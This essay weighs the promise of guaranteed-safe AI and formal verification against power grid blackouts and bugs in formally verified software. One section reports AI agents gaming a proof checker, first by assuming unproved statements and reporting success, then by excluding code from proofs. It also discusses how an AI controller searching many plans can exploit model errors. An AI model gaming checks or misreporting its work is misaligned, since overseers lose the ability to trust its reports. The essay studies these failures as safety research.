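Planners can allow for more uncertainty in a model only for factors that someone thought to include. Critics of guaranteed-safe AI therefore expect little from proofs about the physical world, while supporters want more cautious models. Both sides argue mostly from other examples, such as Mars landers and DNA synthesis, so the infrastructure failures are a separate test of their claims.

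### The case against

Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, so engineers can get guarantees only about rough approximations of physical systems, over short periods. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to show that the lander's software would not fail from bugs in its own code. The proof did not cover the landing itself, or even a defective transistor in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 percent of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so removing every bug would leave the other 80 percent.

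He also points out that a proof describes a design, so somebody has to check that the actual machine matches it. He expects this to take intensive, continuous physical inspection. The grid failures support his point. The Imperial Irrigation District had mistakenly set one transformer's relay far too high in 2011, and many Spanish plants had theirs set too low in 2025. A proof that assumed the intended settings would not have applied to either grid as it was actually configured.

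Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software testing library, objects to the framework itself in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says it has "just moved [the safety problem] around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the real world. He would rather researchers spent the time on threat modeling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why. But threat modeling also depends on somebody thinking of the threat. Hydro-Québec made its list of contingencies by asking what could go wrong, and left out the loss of seven compensators at once.

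Hatfield-Dodds adds that an AI model has far too many internal parameters to reason about formally. Nora Ammann, who now directs Safeguarded AI, largely agrees but thinks this doesn't matter, because the verifier can check what an AI proposes to do without an explanation of how the AI arrived at it.

The infrastructure record strengthens the critics' case because grids should be among the easier systems to model. Dickson's hardest examples involve human bodies and minds, whereas Ammann names electrical grids as a good fit for the method. Grid operators could rely on settled physics, expert staff, decades of measurements and, in Texas, published planning assumptions. They still left out important conditions, though somebody already knew about most of them in general terms. Models of less understood systems are unlikely to have fewer gaps.

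### The case for

Ammann replies that a model has to be sound but not precise, and she applies this to viruses. Researchers could show that a virus can't infect people without simulating a human body, by checking every protein the virus can make against every protein on the surface of human cells and showing that no pair lets the virus in. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann concedes that it is beyond current capabilities.

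Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. This is a fair reply to people who prefer testing, because trusting a good test record also means assuming that future conditions will resemble the tests. It is less effective against Dickson, who also favors formal verification but objects to calling the result a guarantee about the world.

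They also cite the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a deeper theoretical understanding later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4 percent per decade. Better materials and inspections presumably contributed too. Still, the comparison suggests that an imperfect model can prevent many failures, which supports building models more strongly than it supports calling their results guarantees.

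They also argue that an AI can be dangerous only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which would require accurate predictions. If so, accurate world models must be possible. But causing a blackout takes only one sequence of events that works, while a guarantee against blackouts has to cover every sequence that could occur. An AI's world model could therefore be accurate enough to let it do harm but not accurate enough to support a proof of safety.

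### Public assumptions in Texas

The 2021 Texas freeze is a test of the claim that people can audit explicit assumptions. ERCOT had published its figures three months earlier, and anyone could have combined the worst values in them and found a shortage.

If anybody did so before February, it doesn't seem to have changed the preparations. Making the assumptions explicit did not prevent the error, but after the blackout the published figures helped investigators identify which assumptions had failed and by how much.

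Some important assumptions, such as the temperature at which each plant would freeze, were not in the published figures. A formal model would have been better here, because a proof that a plant supplies power at 6°F has to assume that the plant works at 6°F, and a regulator can ask who vouches for that assumption. The assumption might still have been wrong, as many owners' stated temperature limits were in 2021.

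A verifier can also block an action that fails its check, which a published table can't do. That would help with a decision such as how much power to send over a line. It would have helped less with ERCOT's winter assessment, because winter would come even if the plan failed the check, and by November there was little time to winterize hundreds of plants.

Hatfield-Dodds is unconvinced by the replies. He doesn't believe that anyone can build sound overapproximations that still permit useful actions, or verify nontrivial safety properties. He thinks runtime monitoring is an excellent idea, but says it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. He also complains that supporters use narrow, well-understood domains to argue that the method is feasible, but the dangers of advanced AI in general to argue that it matters.

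His point about monitoring is a valid objection to an unconditional guarantee. But the guarantee that Dalrymple and colleagues define holds only if the model is accurate, and monitoring checks whether it is. An engineer can therefore trust the proof and still have good reason to watch for errors in the model. The word "guarantee" makes this condition easy to forget.

He also wants a demonstration, and this is harder to answer. ARIA dropped its planned trials on infrastructure for reasons unrelated to grid failures, so the supporters have no working example on a grid. They can describe cautious models that would have covered South Australia's wind farms or Rogers's routers, but only in hindsight.

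### What a collection of failures can show

Investigators choose cases because something went wrong. If an operator's model classifies a grid as secure and the grid then collapses, the cause is almost always either an event the model did not allow for or a failure to follow the plan. Finding a gap in the model after such a blackout is therefore weak evidence against models, because investigators would find gaps however rarely the model was wrong.

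To tell these apart, someone has to count how often the model was right. Suppose a security program runs every five minutes for ten years, or about 1.05 million times, and wrongly reports that the grid is secure for 100 minutes before one blackout. That is 20 wrong results, or about 2 in 100,000. In this invented example, a serious blackout occurs even though the model is nearly always right.

However, counting only the errors that precede blackouts makes models look more accurate than they are, because most errors do no harm. For example, MISO's two wrong line statuses in 2003 would have attracted little attention if the blackout had not happened the same day.

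The usual reliability statistics don't show how often an operator's security program approved a state that it should have rejected. Utilities report how often customers lose power and for how long, but most of those interruptions start with faults on local distribution lines. Reports of large blackouts cover the transmission grid, but they leave out the occasions when a model was wrong and nothing failed. An operator would need a separate record of these wrong approvals.

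After a blackout, investigators already correct the data and rerun the study. Operators could do the same for ordinary days chosen at random. If they found no wrong approvals on 300 such days, they could be 95 percent confident that at most about 1 percent of days have one. That bound is far too weak to support a guarantee for a year, but it would be a better estimate of the rate of wrong approvals than any collection of disasters can give.

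The record is also indirect evidence about the proposed method, because grid operators rarely tried to build a sound overapproximation. It is better evidence of how hard such a model would be to build.

Most organizations in the western grid were slow to sign a data-sharing agreement even after the 2011 blackout, and investigators in Spain never established why some plants disconnected. These obstacles have little to do with mathematics, and a faster verifier would not remove them. But operators had never needed a sound model to get permission to run, so a rule requiring one might make owners more willing to disclose their settings.

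### Bugs in software that passed its proofs

The best evidence about systems with actual proofs comes from software. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three research systems that keep data consistent across several computers, found in a search that lasted more than eight months.

| Where the bug was | Number |
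|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network, disk and operating system | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specification | 2 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

One of the systems, Chapar, sent messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them, but its proof assumed a reliable network, so its model left out behavior that the real network could produce. In another, IronFleet, a supporting tool could report that a program had passed verification when the proving software had crashed. FirstEnergy's frozen alarms were misleading in the same way, because the failure looked like a sign that nothing was wrong.

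Fonseca and colleagues also changed seven lines of IronFleet to disable the part that discards duplicate requests. The program still passed verification because the specification did not cover duplicates. The developers replied that they knew this and that their definition of correctness did not include discarding duplicates.

The verified protocols themselves held up well. Over one year, users and developers reported 12 protocol bugs in four similar unverified systems. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals because the unverified systems were much larger and had many more users. Jones (2017), in a mailing-list reply about the study, argued that verification should be compared with other ways of checking software that use the same resources. The same comparison applies to grid operators, because money spent on proofs could instead pay for relay tests or tree trimming.

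*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reports a similar pattern in CompCert, a compiler with a proof that it translates programs correctly. CompCert has had far fewer bugs than ordinary compilers, according to the paper. Its bugs were in the specification or in trusted but unverified parts, mostly in the last stage, which prints the finished instructions.

Newer evidence is more disputed. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) describes two cryptographic libraries he helped write. In nine years of use, the older one, HACL*, twice turned out to have errors in its specifications. Users more often found bugs in the unverified code that adapts it to different computers. He wrote in February that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code of the newer library, libcrux.

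*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), a preprint last revised in June, reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, and one of these caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in verified specifications and proofs. Bhargavan's and Kobeissi's accounts may conflict less than they seem to, if Bhargavan was counting errors in the code and Kobeissi also counts errors in the specification of what the code should do. Users need both the code and the specification to be right. *Verification Facade* (2026), another preprint by Kobeissi, reports gaps between the source code and the translated version that the proofs are about.

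Software can also have a sound model of its surroundings. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes AI-written proofs that a program ends normally and without memory errors. The proofs cover every input below 64 megabytes and every response that a model of the operating system allows. A typical proof is about 600,000 lines long, but people have to review hardly any of it because the result depends on only three trusted components. So far the method covers only fairly simple programs that do one thing at a time, but it still supports Ammann's claim that a model can allow for any response without predicting which one will come.

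This evidence is encouraging for proofs, because the verified parts had few faults or none, but it is less encouraging for world models. In the systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied, assumptions failed at interfaces that typically had only a few hundred lines of code, which a careful team can read and test. A grid model has to make assumptions about thousands of plants, lines and customers, and much of the equipment belongs to other companies.

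### A controller that searches for errors

Software and power grids mostly encounter errors in their models by accident, but an AI controller might find them by searching. It compares many possible actions and picks one that scores well in the model. If the model scores a bad action too highly, the controller is more likely to pick it.

Suppose a controller needs a plan that keeps a line within its limit, but every plan it considers would overload the line by 50 MW. The model's error in predicting the flow varies randomly from plan to plan, with a standard deviation of 20 MW. A plan passes the check only if the model understates the flow by at least 50 MW, which has a probability of about 0.6 percent.

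| Plans tried | Chance that at least one unsafe plan passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% |
| 5 | 3% |
| 100 | 46% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% |

A program that tries a thousand plans will almost certainly get a false approval, while a person who tries a few seldom will. This estimate treats the errors as independent, which exaggerates the danger because similar plans usually have similar errors. But the program could also learn which kinds of plan tend to pass, which would increase the danger. If the model is sound, meaning that its ranges always include the true flow, no unsafe plan passes, however many the program tries. Soundness therefore matters more than average accuracy when a program searches through many plans.

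Past operation is an unreliable basis for estimating ε, the chance per step that the model is wrong, because human operators may have avoided conditions in which the model is poor, and a new controller may not. Dalrymple and colleagues say that designers should assume that powerful AI will create unfamiliar situations. They want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to keep optimizing. But a grid controller would also have to keep costs down, which rewards running lines close to their modeled limits.

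AI agents have already exploited weak checks in software. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write and verify security programs under human supervision. In one early project, an agent couldn't prove some of the required statements, so it told the proving software to assume them and reported success. Human review caught this, and Philipp added an instruction against it. The agent then excluded pieces of code from the proof in many places. He could not ban such exclusions outright, because they are sometimes legitimate.

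Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, describes how the same thing could happen with a physical model. A warehouse delivery robot has learned mostly from the main corridor. It finds a shortcut that its model predicts is safe, because the model's data doesn't include the forklifts there. Delgrange proposes that the verifier treat such a route as uncertified until the robot has enough data about it.

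There is little direct evidence of how often an AI controller would exploit errors in a model of a physical system such as a grid. Philipp's agents evaded a check on software, Delgrange's robot is hypothetical, and no AI controller was running the grids that blacked out.

### AI that finds missing assumptions

The ability to search could also help people correct models before using them. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an experiment with a file compression program whose authors had proved it correct in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. An agent running Anthropic's model Claude tested the program more than 105 million times without being told about the proof. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in the software that runs every Lean program. It also found a way to crash the program's archive reader,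 which nobody had verified.

In September 2026, researchers using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 found a disagreement between Lean's logical definition of a text function and the compiled program that implements it. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows how this made Lean accept a false proof of that theorem. Lean's core checker was not at fault, because the proof used an option that also trusts the compiler. Lean lists this extra assumption on request, so the assumption is explicit and people can audit it. The Lean team fixed the problem within five days.

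Dickson expects AI to help much more with proving than with modeling and specification. Philipp's experience partly supports him. One cryptographic program took about six hours of supervision, compared with about six weeks of work for a junior developer on a similar one. But when an agent put two items in the wrong order while calculating encryption keys, every proof still passed, because no specification stated the order. Philipp found the error only when the program failed to communicate with an independent one.

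Ammann expects AI to help with modeling too, by suggesting changes and pointing out surprising consequences of a draft. She wants human experts to stay in charge of writing the model, because an AI that did the whole job could introduce its mistakes, or its own aims, into the model meant to constrain it. The faults AI found around Lean suggest that it can already help people find assumptions they missed, at least in software.

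Grids are harder to search this way. An agent can crash a compression program repeatedly, but it can't be allowed to black out a region to find out which relays act too early. It could instead compare relay settings, maintenance records and measurements from past disturbances with the operator's model. A program with access to both the intended and the actual settings could easily have spotted the Imperial Irrigation District's mistake. Getting such data may be harder than checking it, as it was for investigators in Spain.
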